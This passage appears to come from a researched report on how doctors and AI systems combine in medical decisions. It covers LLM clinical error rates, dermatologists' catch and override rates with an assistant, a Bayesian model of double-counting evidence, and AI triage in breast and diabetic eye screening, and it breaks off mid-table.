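For each case, three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. The lists contained 4,249 actions in total. An answer made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or more, which a doctor should recommend, and an error of commission if it included one rated 3 or less, which a doctor should not recommend. An error counted as severe only if all three raters placed the action at the extreme end of the scale. Another language model compared each answer with the list, and it agreed with doctors about as closely as doctors agreed with each other.

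In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to prevent another reaction.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that look up medical sources before answering. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% for the best system to 24.6% for the worst, and the clinical tools did best as a group. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard for a doctor to catch. Careful reading can reveal a wrong drug, but the doctor has to think of a missing test unprompted.

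The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 variants, ten for each case, that changed details of the description without changing the right advice, such as by adding an irrelevant illness to the patient's history. A language model proposed 20 changes to each case, and specialists picked the ten to use. Every model did worse on the variants. A doctor who reads only one answer can't tell whether a slightly different description would have produced a different answer.

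A plan to do nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models. Wu and colleagues fairly argue from this figure that withholding AI also has risks, especially where specialists are scarce. But doing nothing is an easy standard to beat, because a primary care doctor waiting for a specialist's reply will usually do something. The models should be compared with what the doctor would have done without AI.

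The error rates probably overestimate harm to patients. The scoring often counted an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might take for granted. The researchers also chose cases for their clinical significance. The rates are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting how many patients a system would injure.

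### Why advised doctors scored below the models

Wu and colleagues then gave the same cases to 101 US doctors in internal medicine, family medicine, emergency medicine and general practice. Each doctor wrote plans for six patients: two with ordinary references and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. A plan's score fell when it omitted valuable actions or included harmful ones, and a severe error counted 24 times as much as a mild one.

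Doctors scored higher with GPT-5.4, or with a free choice of tools, than with ordinary references, but doctors who used AI scored below leading models working alone. Some doctors with access to the AI never used it, and those who did sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate actions that the doctor left out of the plan.

Although the doctors' final plans were worse than the models', the researchers concluded that doctors and AI complement each other, because each suggested some valuable actions that the other omitted. When the researchers added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to the doctors' own plans, the combined plans scored higher than either the doctors' plans or GPT-5.4's.

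This is good evidence that the doctors knew useful things that were missing from the AI's answers, but it has two limits. First, nobody wrote the combined plans, and a doctor who could add to the AI's plan could also delete from it. Second, the comparison was with what GPT-5.4 said in these short chats. A model given the full case and a careful prompt may produce a more complete answer, which the combined plans might not beat. The result supports asking doctors what the AI has missed, which is a different job from deciding which of its recommendations to keep.

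### The catch rate in a study of dermatologists

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Cancer Research Center, reports enough detail to calculate how often doctors caught the AI's errors and how often they overrode its correct answers. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages behind its answer. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether each citation supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

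Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question.

Final decisions can be compared with CORA's answers by using the paper's other counts, although the paper doesn't print that table. The doctors started with the wrong answer in 215 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of these and wrong in 44. They started with the right answer in 521 decisions, and CORA was wrong in 48 of these. CORA was therefore wrong in 92 decisions. The doctors kept the right answer in 31 of the 48 where they had started with it, and never reached it in the 44 where they had started with the wrong one.

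| | Doctor finally right | Doctor finally wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA's error rate was therefore 92/736, or 12.5%. The catch rate was 31/92, or 34%, and the wrongful override rate was 67/644, or about 10%. The error formula from earlier then gives the advised error rate:

0.125 × (1 − 0.337) + 0.875 × 0.104 = 0.174

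The advised doctors were wrong 17.4% of the time, while CORA alone would have been wrong 12.5% of the time. Review by these doctors would reduce errors only if the AI's error rate were above about 24%.

The doctors prevented 31 errors and introduced 67. Even ignoring the doctors' time, their review did more good than harm only if the errors they prevented were, on average, more than about 2.2 times as harmful as the ones they introduced (67/31). That could be true if, for example, the AI's errors were mostly missed cancers and the wrongful overrides mostly led to unnecessary biopsies. The study didn't measure severity, so we don't know whether the review was worthwhile.

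Most of the loss came from doctors trusting CORA too little. In 61 of the 67 wrongful overrides, the doctor started with a wrong answer, saw CORA's right one, and still answered wrong. In the other six, the doctor and CORA had both been right, but the doctor switched to a wrong answer.

The case for review would probably be weaker with a better model. CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, which the researchers chose because a clinic could run it on its own computers. When CORA ran on GPT-5 instead, it answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. If doctors corrected that version's wrong answers and overrode its right ones at the same rates as before, they would introduce about four errors for each one they prevented. But they might override a better model less often.

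### When a citation makes a wrong answer convincing

Doctors' resistance to wrong advice depended heavily on the citations. In the 48 decisions where the doctor started out right and CORA was wrong, doctors kept their correct answer 92% of the time (23 of 25) when they saw no citation supporting CORA's answer, but 34.8% of the time (8 of 23) when they thought at least one did. Citations also helped doctors accept good advice. When the doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor switched in 76.9% of cases with a supporting citation and 34% without one.

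Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the evidence that makes an answer correct. A doctor who checks the passage and recognises the topic may think they have verified the answer. This is a problem for the US exemption for decision-support software, which requires that doctors can review the basis of a recommendation. The doctors using CORA could review its citations, and they still accepted wrong answers.

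The fall from 92% to 34.8% comes from very few decisions, and the citations may not have caused it. Doctors rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a doctor who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to say that the citations supported it. To separate the effect of the citations from that of the answer, researchers would have to randomly attach good, irrelevant and contradictory citations to both right and wrong answers.

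Distrusting answers without a supporting citation also led doctors to reject correct ones. In 75 decisions, doctors saw no such citation and either their first answer or CORA's was correct, but not both. CORA was correct in 50 of these. The doctors finished with the right answer in 40, fewer than if they had always followed CORA. They kept nearly all of their own correct answers but rejected 33 of CORA's 50 correct answers.

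Other experiments have shown automation bias more directly. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which researchers deliberately gave clinicians biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and showing them visual explanations of the AI's output didn't fully prevent the drop.

### Catches and overrides in other medical tasks

Automation bias makes doctors catch fewer of the AI's errors, but doctors can also trust AI too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at reading chest X-rays by one standard measure, but seeing its output didn't improve their accuracy on average. The team attributed this to "automation neglect", the radiologists' tendency to give the AI's output less weight than it deserved. Advice helped most when the radiologist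 was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposed that AI should read the cases it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, published counts from seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's output and then decided. These studies used images, videos and heart traces, and the AI was not a language model. The same calculation as for CORA gives the following rates:

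| Task | AI error rate | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | AI error rate above which review helps | Advised doctors compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 24% | Worse |
| Bleeding risk in colonoscopy videos | 17% | 49% | 16% | 25% | Worse |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% | Slightly worse |
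| Knee injuries on MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% | Worse |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | 38% | Worse |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 20% | 63% | 10% | 14% | Better |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 22% | 86% | 11% | 11% | Better |
| Colorectal lesions on video | 27% | 42% | 5% | 12% | Better |

Catching most of the AI's errors is not enough to make review worthwhile. The radiologists reading knee scans caught two-thirds of the AI's errors but still did worse than the AI, because they overrode one in five of its correct outputs. The doctors who assessed colorectal lesions caught only 42% of errors but rarely overrode a correct output, and they did better than the AI.

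Campagner and colleagues explain the failures as a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages doctors from correcting it. The counts don't fit this very well, since doctors in the knee study often disagreed with the AI, and too many of their disagreements were mistaken. A simpler explanation is that when the AI is more accurate than the doctor, it will be right in most of their disagreements, so a doctor who can't tell which ones are exceptions will lose accuracy by overriding it.

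Five of the seven studies simulated the AI, and the doctors beat it in only one of those. In the two studies with a real AI tool, on spinal fractures and colorectal lesions, the doctors improved on its results. Doctors may find real systems' mistakes easier to recognise than simulated ones, but two studies are too few to tell, and the spinal study used only 12 images.

### Why a better AI can make the doctor's contribution harmful

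*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model that helps to explain how adding a well-informed person can make decisions worse. In the model, a person has some information of their own, receives an AI's estimate and has to combine the two. An ideal user knows how reliable each source is and how much the two overlap, so advice never harms their decisions because they can give it exactly the weight it deserves. They also never do worse than the AI alone, since they could always repeat its answer.

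People tend to treat two sources as independent even when they draw on the same evidence, a mistake called correlation neglect. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is about 6.5%. If both do so independently, it is about 83%. But if the AI's flag merely repeats what the doctor saw in the same scan, the chance is still about 6.5%. A doctor who ignores the overlap will think it is 83%, and may start treating someone who is probably healthy.

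The full model replaces yes-or-no flags with estimates of a quantity and measures accuracy by the average squared error. The precision of a source is 1 divided by the variance of its errors, so a more precise source is less noisy. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows in advance, h the precision of the doctor's information and a the precision of the AI's. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's information that the doctor already has. The average errors are:

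- doctor alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + a)
- doctor who ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a
- ideal user: 1/(p + h + n), where n is the precision of the part of the AI's information that is new to the doctor

The term 2λa/T² is the penalty for overlap, and it disappears when λ is zero. With p and h both set to 1 and half of the AI's information already known to the doctor, the errors are:

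| AI precision (a) | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor who ignores overlap | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 1.8 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

In the first two rows, even the doctor who ignores the overlap does better with the AI than either would alone. In the last row, the AI is so precise that this doctor makes its answers worse. That starts to happen when the AI's precision passes about 1.41, which Amin and colleagues call the automation threshold. The doctor still has information that the AI lacks, but counts the shared evidence twice, and above that threshold the double-counting does more harm than the extra information does good.

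Even a weak AI helps a doctor who already has less than half of its information. If the doctor has more than half, a weak AI makes the doctor worse, and it starts to help only when a is greater than (p + h)(2λ − 1). When this overlap is very high (above 75% when p and h are equal), the advised doctor is never the best option. The doctor alone is best until the AI becomes more accurate than the doctor, and the AI alone is best after that.

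Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually outperforms people advised by AI if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. But the AI may never reach the threshold, because in their model some information may be unavailable to it, such as what a doctor notices during a physical examination. In the example above, if the available information limited the AI to a precision of 1.2, the advised doctor would always do better. People may also learn to make fewer mistakes of this kind, particularly if the software shows which parts of its advice rest on evidence they haven't seen. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what doctors miss, which would reduce the overlap directly.

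Nobody has yet measured the overlap in a medical trial, so we can't use the model to locate the threshold for any real task. The model may also describe the wrong mistake. The dermatologists' most harmful habit was sticking to their own wrong answers, which double-counting, overconfidence or distrust of AI could equally explain.

### From written cases to patients

Some researchers think AI will soon pass this threshold in much of medicine. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, Emanuel and colleagues argued in *JAMA* in August 2026 that AI alone will probably soon outperform doctors using AI at five basic cognitive tasks. But much of the evidence comes from written cases, which differ from practice in ways that could make the human check look better or worse than it is.

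The dermatology study shows the problem most clearly, because it used multiple-choice questions. The doctor had only the text that CORA had, and couldn't examine the patient, ask another question or remember last month's visit. This removes one of the main reasons for having a doctor, and probably lowers the catch rate. But the doctors also had to rate every citation before they could continue, and nothing in a busy clinic enforces that much care. Because the correct answer was always on the list, neither the doctors nor the AI could make the errors of omission that dominated in NOHARM. Choosing the wrong option also had no consequences for anyone. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* likewise calls reliance on multiple-choice questions a critical limitation of research on language models in kidney medicine.

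Simulated consultations are more realistic than written cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. The gain is about the same size as in the written studies, but it does not show whether patients recover.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that enrolled 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with GPT-4o and 51 to work without it. The model read the officer's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal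 with its advice, which the officer could ignore.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely. Independent reviewers found no serious harm caused by the AI, although the study would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan when they had the AI.

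The trial also examined how officers responded to 1,000 red alerts, which marked what the AI considered critical problems. A panel of Kenyan family doctors rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. At least 634 of these involved advice that the panel rated as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, since all but 82 of the 1,000 alerts received that rating.

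These officers were much more likely to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice, at least when the AI raised a red alert. That may partly explain why better recommendations changed patients' health so little, along with the short follow-up and the already low rate of treatment failure. The researchers didn't assign any patients to the AI's plan alone, so the trial can't show whether patients would have done better without the officers' changes.

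## Breast cancer screening: fewer human readings per scan

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to find cancers before they cause symptoms. In most European programmes two radiologists read every scan, so a programme can give AI part of the reading and still have a radiologist make the decision. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with about 106,000 women. Studies in Spain and Norway have since examined what happens if AI clears low-risk scans by itself.

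### Double reading, recall and interval cancers

In double reading, two radiologists look at each mammogram and decide whether the woman should come back for more tests (a recall) or the scan shows no sign of cancer. They can take difficult scans to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites an estimate that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A programme that screens 10,000 women therefore needs 10,000 extra readings to find four or five more cancers.

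An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that these make up around 30% of cancers in screened women. Some grow quickly after the scan, some don't show up on a mammogram, and some are visible but the radiologist misses them. Lång and colleagues report that when researchers re-examined the earlier mammograms, they found highly suspicious signs in about 20–30% of cases. Interval cancers tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, so an increase in them would be a serious warning about any new way of reading scans.

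Several features make screening a good place to remove human work gradually. The second radiologist repeats the first one's work, so removing one still leaves a person in charge. More than 99% of the scans show no cancer. The question is the same every time, and cancer registries eventually reveal most of the mistakes, whoever made them. Programmes also have a strong motive to reduce human readings. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that a shortage of experienced breast radiologists makes double reading difficult to sustain in several countries.

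### How MASAI divided the reading

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI researchers randomly assigned women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading without AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and the score determined how many radiologists read it. The shares below come from the first 40,000 women in the AI group.

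| AI score | Share of scans | Radiologists | What the radiologists saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 77% | One | The score |
| 8–9 | 16% | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | 7% | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |

Radiologists saw the score from the start but read each scan before turning on the marks. Lång and colleagues showed the score first because they expected a low score to make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm, and a high score to make them less likely to dismiss a cancer. They were trying to make use of automation bias, which other researchers treat as a hazard. For the riskiest 1% of scans, radiologists had instructions to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan as usual.

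At least one radiologist read every scan in both groups, and only a radiologist could decide on a recall. MASAI therefore tested whether a programme could drop the second radiologist for most scans if the remaining one had AI advice. It did not test what happens when AI makes the decision.

### Results of the trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) then reported the interval cancers after two years of follow-up.

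| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI. This design could not have reduced readings much further, since one person still had to read each scan. Radiologists also found 29% more cancers with almost the same number of false positives.

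Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, with interval cancers counted as misses. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, so screening found 338 of about 420 cancers in the AI group and 262 of about 355 in the other. The AI group had about 65 more cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the totals nearly equal. The most likely explanation is that AI-supported reading found cancers that would otherwise have been missed until a later screening.

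Finding a cancer earlier helps if it would have become dangerous, but some cancers never do, and treatment then harms the patient without any benefit. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancers, which haven't begun to invade surrounding tissue. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The rise in sensitivity may therefore overstate how much patients gained. The next round of screening should help settle this by showing whether the AI group has fewer advanced cancers.

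### What a 20% margin allows

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is worse than the old one by more than a fixed amount, called the margin, whereas most trials test whether it is better. Researchers use this design when the new option has some other advantage, which in MASAI was less work. The margin was 20%, so AI-supported reading would pass if the results ruled out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. Lång and colleagues set the margin by considering workload and interval cancers together, so it is a judgement about how much extra risk the saved work might justify.

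The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The interval includes 1, so the reduction could be due to chance. Its upper end is below 1.20, so the trial met its 20% non-inferiority margin, but it would have failed with a 10% margin. Standard reading had 17.6 interval cancers per 10,000 women, and the margin allowed about 21.1 with AI. If the standard rate is taken as exact, the confidence interval for the AI rate runs from about 11.4 to 20.8.

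This is good evidence for dropping the second reader from most scans in a programme like the Swedish one, but it comes from one reading centre, with experienced radiologists, one AI system and one make of mammography machine. England has begun a much larger trial, called EDITH, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

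Margins can also compound when a programme removes people in stages. Suppose it drops the second reader after a trial with a 20% margin, then lets AI clear scans after another trial with the same margin that uses the new arrangement as its baseline. Interval cancers could end up 44% higher than under double reading (1.2 × 1.2), even though each change stayed within its margin. Later trials should therefore still use ordinary double reading as the baseline.

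### Letting AI clear scans alone

The idea of clearing scans without a radiologist is older than MASAI. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes a simulation on past scans in which AI could have cleared the lowest-scoring 60% without missing any cancer that radiologists had found at screening.

The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, tested this prospectively in 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Researchers evaluated every scan under two strategies, according to *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* by ScreenPoint Medical, the company that makes Transpara. One was standard double reading. In the other, low-risk scans counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

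Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that AI cleared about two-thirds of the scans, cutting radiologists' work by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%. Per 10,000 women, that is 10 more cancers found and 70 more women recalled. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. Detection and recalls stayed stable for tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture.

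The gain of 10 cancers is the number of extra cancers found in the scans that radiologists read, minus any missed in the scans that AI cleared. A programme needs to know the number missed separately, because finding one woman's cancer early does not help another woman whose cancer the AI missed. AITIC was also safer than real use would be, since every woman had standard double reading as well.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 past tomosynthesis scans from Norway, in which AI would read first and pass only high-risk scans to a radiologist. Human reading would fall by about 70%, but the programme would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If a programme finds 60 cancers per 10,000 women, it would miss one or two of them.

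Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 26 studies published up to the end of 2025 and concluded that the evidence supports AI for triage and as a second reader, but not as an autonomous replacement for radiologists. The accuracy of AI working alone varied so much between studies that they recommend testing it locally before any programme adopts it. AITIC's results came out after the review's cut-off but don't overturn this conclusion, since two radiologists still read every scan that the AI didn't clear.

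### Routing by confidence

AITIC's design is an example of routing by confidence, in which AI decides the high-confidence cases and people decide the rest. In breast screening, AI only clears the low-scoring scans, which are the least likely to show cancer. People still decide whether to recall women whose scans look suspicious.

In MASAI, a low score was strong evidence that a woman had no cancer that a radiologist could see, but a score of 10 meant about a one in 14 chance of cancer. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 2,875 had a score of 10. Radiologists recalled 416 of them, and 208 had cancer. If the software had recalled everyone with a score of 10, nearly 2,500 more women would have come back for tests, most of them healthy.

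Radiologists sometimes use other information to dismiss scans that an AI has flagged. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study of 10,889 women in Scotland. The AI flagged scans from 1,345 women whom two radiologists had not recalled. After another look, radiologists recalled 55 of these women and found 11 more cancers. They decided not to recall the other 1,290, in more than half of cases because the scans showed no notable change from earlier mammograms. In the Norwegian study, giving the AI earlier mammograms did not significantly improve its accuracy.

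Some information isn't in the images. In MASAI, about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 happened because the woman reported a symptom, such as a lump. A programme that lets AI clear scans would need to ask every woman about symptoms and send those who report any to a person, whatever their score. It would also need people to read the scans that the AI can't. In MASAI, less than 1% of scans got no score from Transpara, but about 10% of the scans sent to GEMINI's software fell outside its intended use.

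Such arrangements may last for economic reasons. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, studied computer vision tasks across many jobs and found that the cost of greater accuracy rises steeply as a system approaches perfection. It is therefore often cheapest to automate part of a task and pay people to do the rest. This argument is weaker where one product serves a whole country, because many users share the cost of improving it.

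### Choosing the threshold

The threshold is the score below which AI clears a scan. Lång and colleagues published the number of cancers at each level of risk, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of different thresholds. Per 10,000 women with a score, their figures come to:

| AI score | Women | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 7,676 | 1.5 |
| 8–9 | 1,600 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 724 | 52.4 |

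If AI clears a scan, the programme loses any cancer that a radiologist would have found in it. Leaving out consensus meetings, four ways of dividing the work compare as follows:

| Who reads the scans | Readings per 10,000 women | Cancers lost to AI clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 20,000 | None |
| MASAI: one radiologist for scores 1–9, two for 10 | 10,724 | None |
| AI clears 1–7, one radiologist reads 8–9, two read 10 | 3,048 | 1.5 |
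| AI clears 1–9, two radiologists read 10 | 1,448 | 9.1 |

Moving from MASAI's method to clearing scores of 1 to 7 saves about 5,000 readings for each additional cancer missed, or about 100 hours of a radiologist's time at the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Clearing scores of 8 and 9 as well saves only about 210 readings, or four hours, for each further cancer missed. Few people would give up a cancer diagnosis to save four hours of work, but a hundred hours is a harder choice, especially where radiologists are scarce. Double reading finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 additional readings, so a radiologist would find more cancers as an ordinary second reader than by checking scans with scores of 1 to 7.

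MASAI's AI group had 15.5 interval cancers per 10,000 women, compared with 17.6 under standard double reading. If every lost cancer became an interval cancer, clearing scans scored 1 to 7 would raise the AI group's rate to about 17.0, still slightly below the rate under double reading. Clearing scans scored 1 to 9 would raise it to 24.6, well above the 21.1 that the trial's margin allowed.

These estimates are rough. Only six women with scores of 1 to 7 had a cancer that radiologists found, so the true loss could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 3.3 per 10,000. The radiologist also knew the score was low, and two radiologists without AI might have found more. But some of the missed cancers would grow slowly enough for the next screening to find them in time.

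A software update can also change what a threshold means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of one product on the same kind of scans. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. This update would have made it safer to clear low-scoring scans, but another could make it less safe. Earlier work suggested that changes to mammography machines could also affect the AI, so the GEMINI researchers paused updates to theirs during the study. A programme should therefore recheck its threshold on stored scans with known outcomes before it installs an update. Lång and colleagues kept MASAI's mammograms partly for this purpose.

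### Whether radiologists would lose skill or change their standards

Clearing the easiest scans leaves radiologists with a higher share of cancers among the scans they read. In the example above, clearing scans scored 1 to 7 raises that share from about 6 to about 26 per 1,000. Critics worry that radiologists will forget how varied normal breasts look, rely on the AI's marks, or start to expect cancer and recall too many women.

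AITIC gives some support to the worry about recalls. Under the AI strategy, radiologists read about 36% of the scans and recalled about 15% of those. Under standard reading, they could have recalled at most about 13% of the same scans, even if every recall had come from that group. The radiologists therefore became more willing to recall, but the trial can't show whether this was because they expected more cancers or the AI marked more suspicious areas. In MASAI, where radiologists also read the low-risk scans and knew the scores, the false positive rate hardly changed overall, though it was higher with AI among women aged 60 and over.

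The evidence on loss of skill is weaker. MASAI's 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they did both throughout the trial. Their detection rate without AI was 5.1 per 1,000 among the first 80,000 women and 5.0 over the whole trial, with no sign of decline. But regularly reading without AI also kept them in practice. The 20-month trial therefore can't rule out that radiologists who used AI every day for five years would do worse when it failed.

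The advantage of AI-supported reading grew during the trial, from 20% more cancers detected at the interim analysis to 29% more at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the system and perhaps came to trust it more. That trust helps as long as the AI is right, but Lång and colleagues warned that good results could lead to over-reliance. Experience with earlier software also gives some reason for caution. Ciurescu and colleagues note that computer-aided detection, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms in the 2000s, failed to improve accuracy in a large study of ordinary practice and made some measures worse.

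Radiologists could also become better at recognising cancer. One who reads 5,000 scans a year now sees about 30 cancers. If AI cleared the low-risk scans and the same radiologist still read 5,000 a year, the number would be nearer 130. Radiologists would get less practice with normal scans, but a programme could counter this by mixing a random sample of cleared scans back into the reading list without showing their scores.

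As with other rare errors, such a sample would do little to measure how many cancers the AI misses. In a programme that screens 100,000 women a year, radiologists rereading 5% of the scans scored 1 to 7 would find less than one cancer a year at MASAI's rate. Cancer registries would count far more of the misses, but the interval cancers from a given round of screening take two years or more to appear.

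## Diabetic eye screening: a diagnosis without a doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a diabetic eye screening system and the first AI in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image. Its maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore. In the breast screening trials, by contrast, radiologists still read every suspicious scan.

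Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina long before the patient notices anything. Treatment works best early, so US guidelines recommend an eye examination every year, but many patients don't have one. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites examination rates of 50–60% among people with diabetes on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, and 30–40% in smaller health systems and low-income city populations. Without an AI test, many patients would therefore not be tested at all.

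### How the test works

Clinic staff take two photographs of each eye and send them to a remote server, which processes them in seconds. One algorithm checks whether the photographs are good enough. If they are, separate detectors look for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm then combines their findings into one result for the patient.

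The software can give only two diagnostic results, unlike the open-ended generative devices in the FDA's 2026 discussion paper. According to the FDA's announcement, reprinted in Drug Discovery and Development, one result is more than mild retinopathy, with an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist, and the other is negative, with an instruction to test again in 12 months. The primary care doctor, who usually has no training in reading retinal photographs, passes on the result.

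### The pivotal trial

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind the FDA's decision. The researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care sites in the first seven months of 2017. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, so it was important to protect against bias. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began and denied IDx access to the software, images and results until the data were final.

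The people who took the photographs had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Their inexperience matters more for an autonomous system than for an advisory one, because a specialist who reads a poor photograph can see that it is poor. The software found 87% of cases in the clinics, whereas an almost identical version had found 97% in a laboratory test on stored images.

Poorer photographs explain only part of the drop, since the trial also used a stricter reference standard. After the AI test, a certified photographer took three-dimensional photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's images, and a scan that shows swelling in the macula, the area used for central vision. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the AI's output. In the laboratory test, experts had graded the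 same images as the software, so disease outside the frame didn't count as a miss. A patient with a negative result may not see an eye doctor for a year, so a trial of an autonomous system has to count disease that the system's photographs leave out.

The researchers agreed on performance goals with the FDA in advance. Specificity is the share of people without the disease who test negative.

| Measure | Goal | Result | 95% confidence interval |
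|---|---|---|---|
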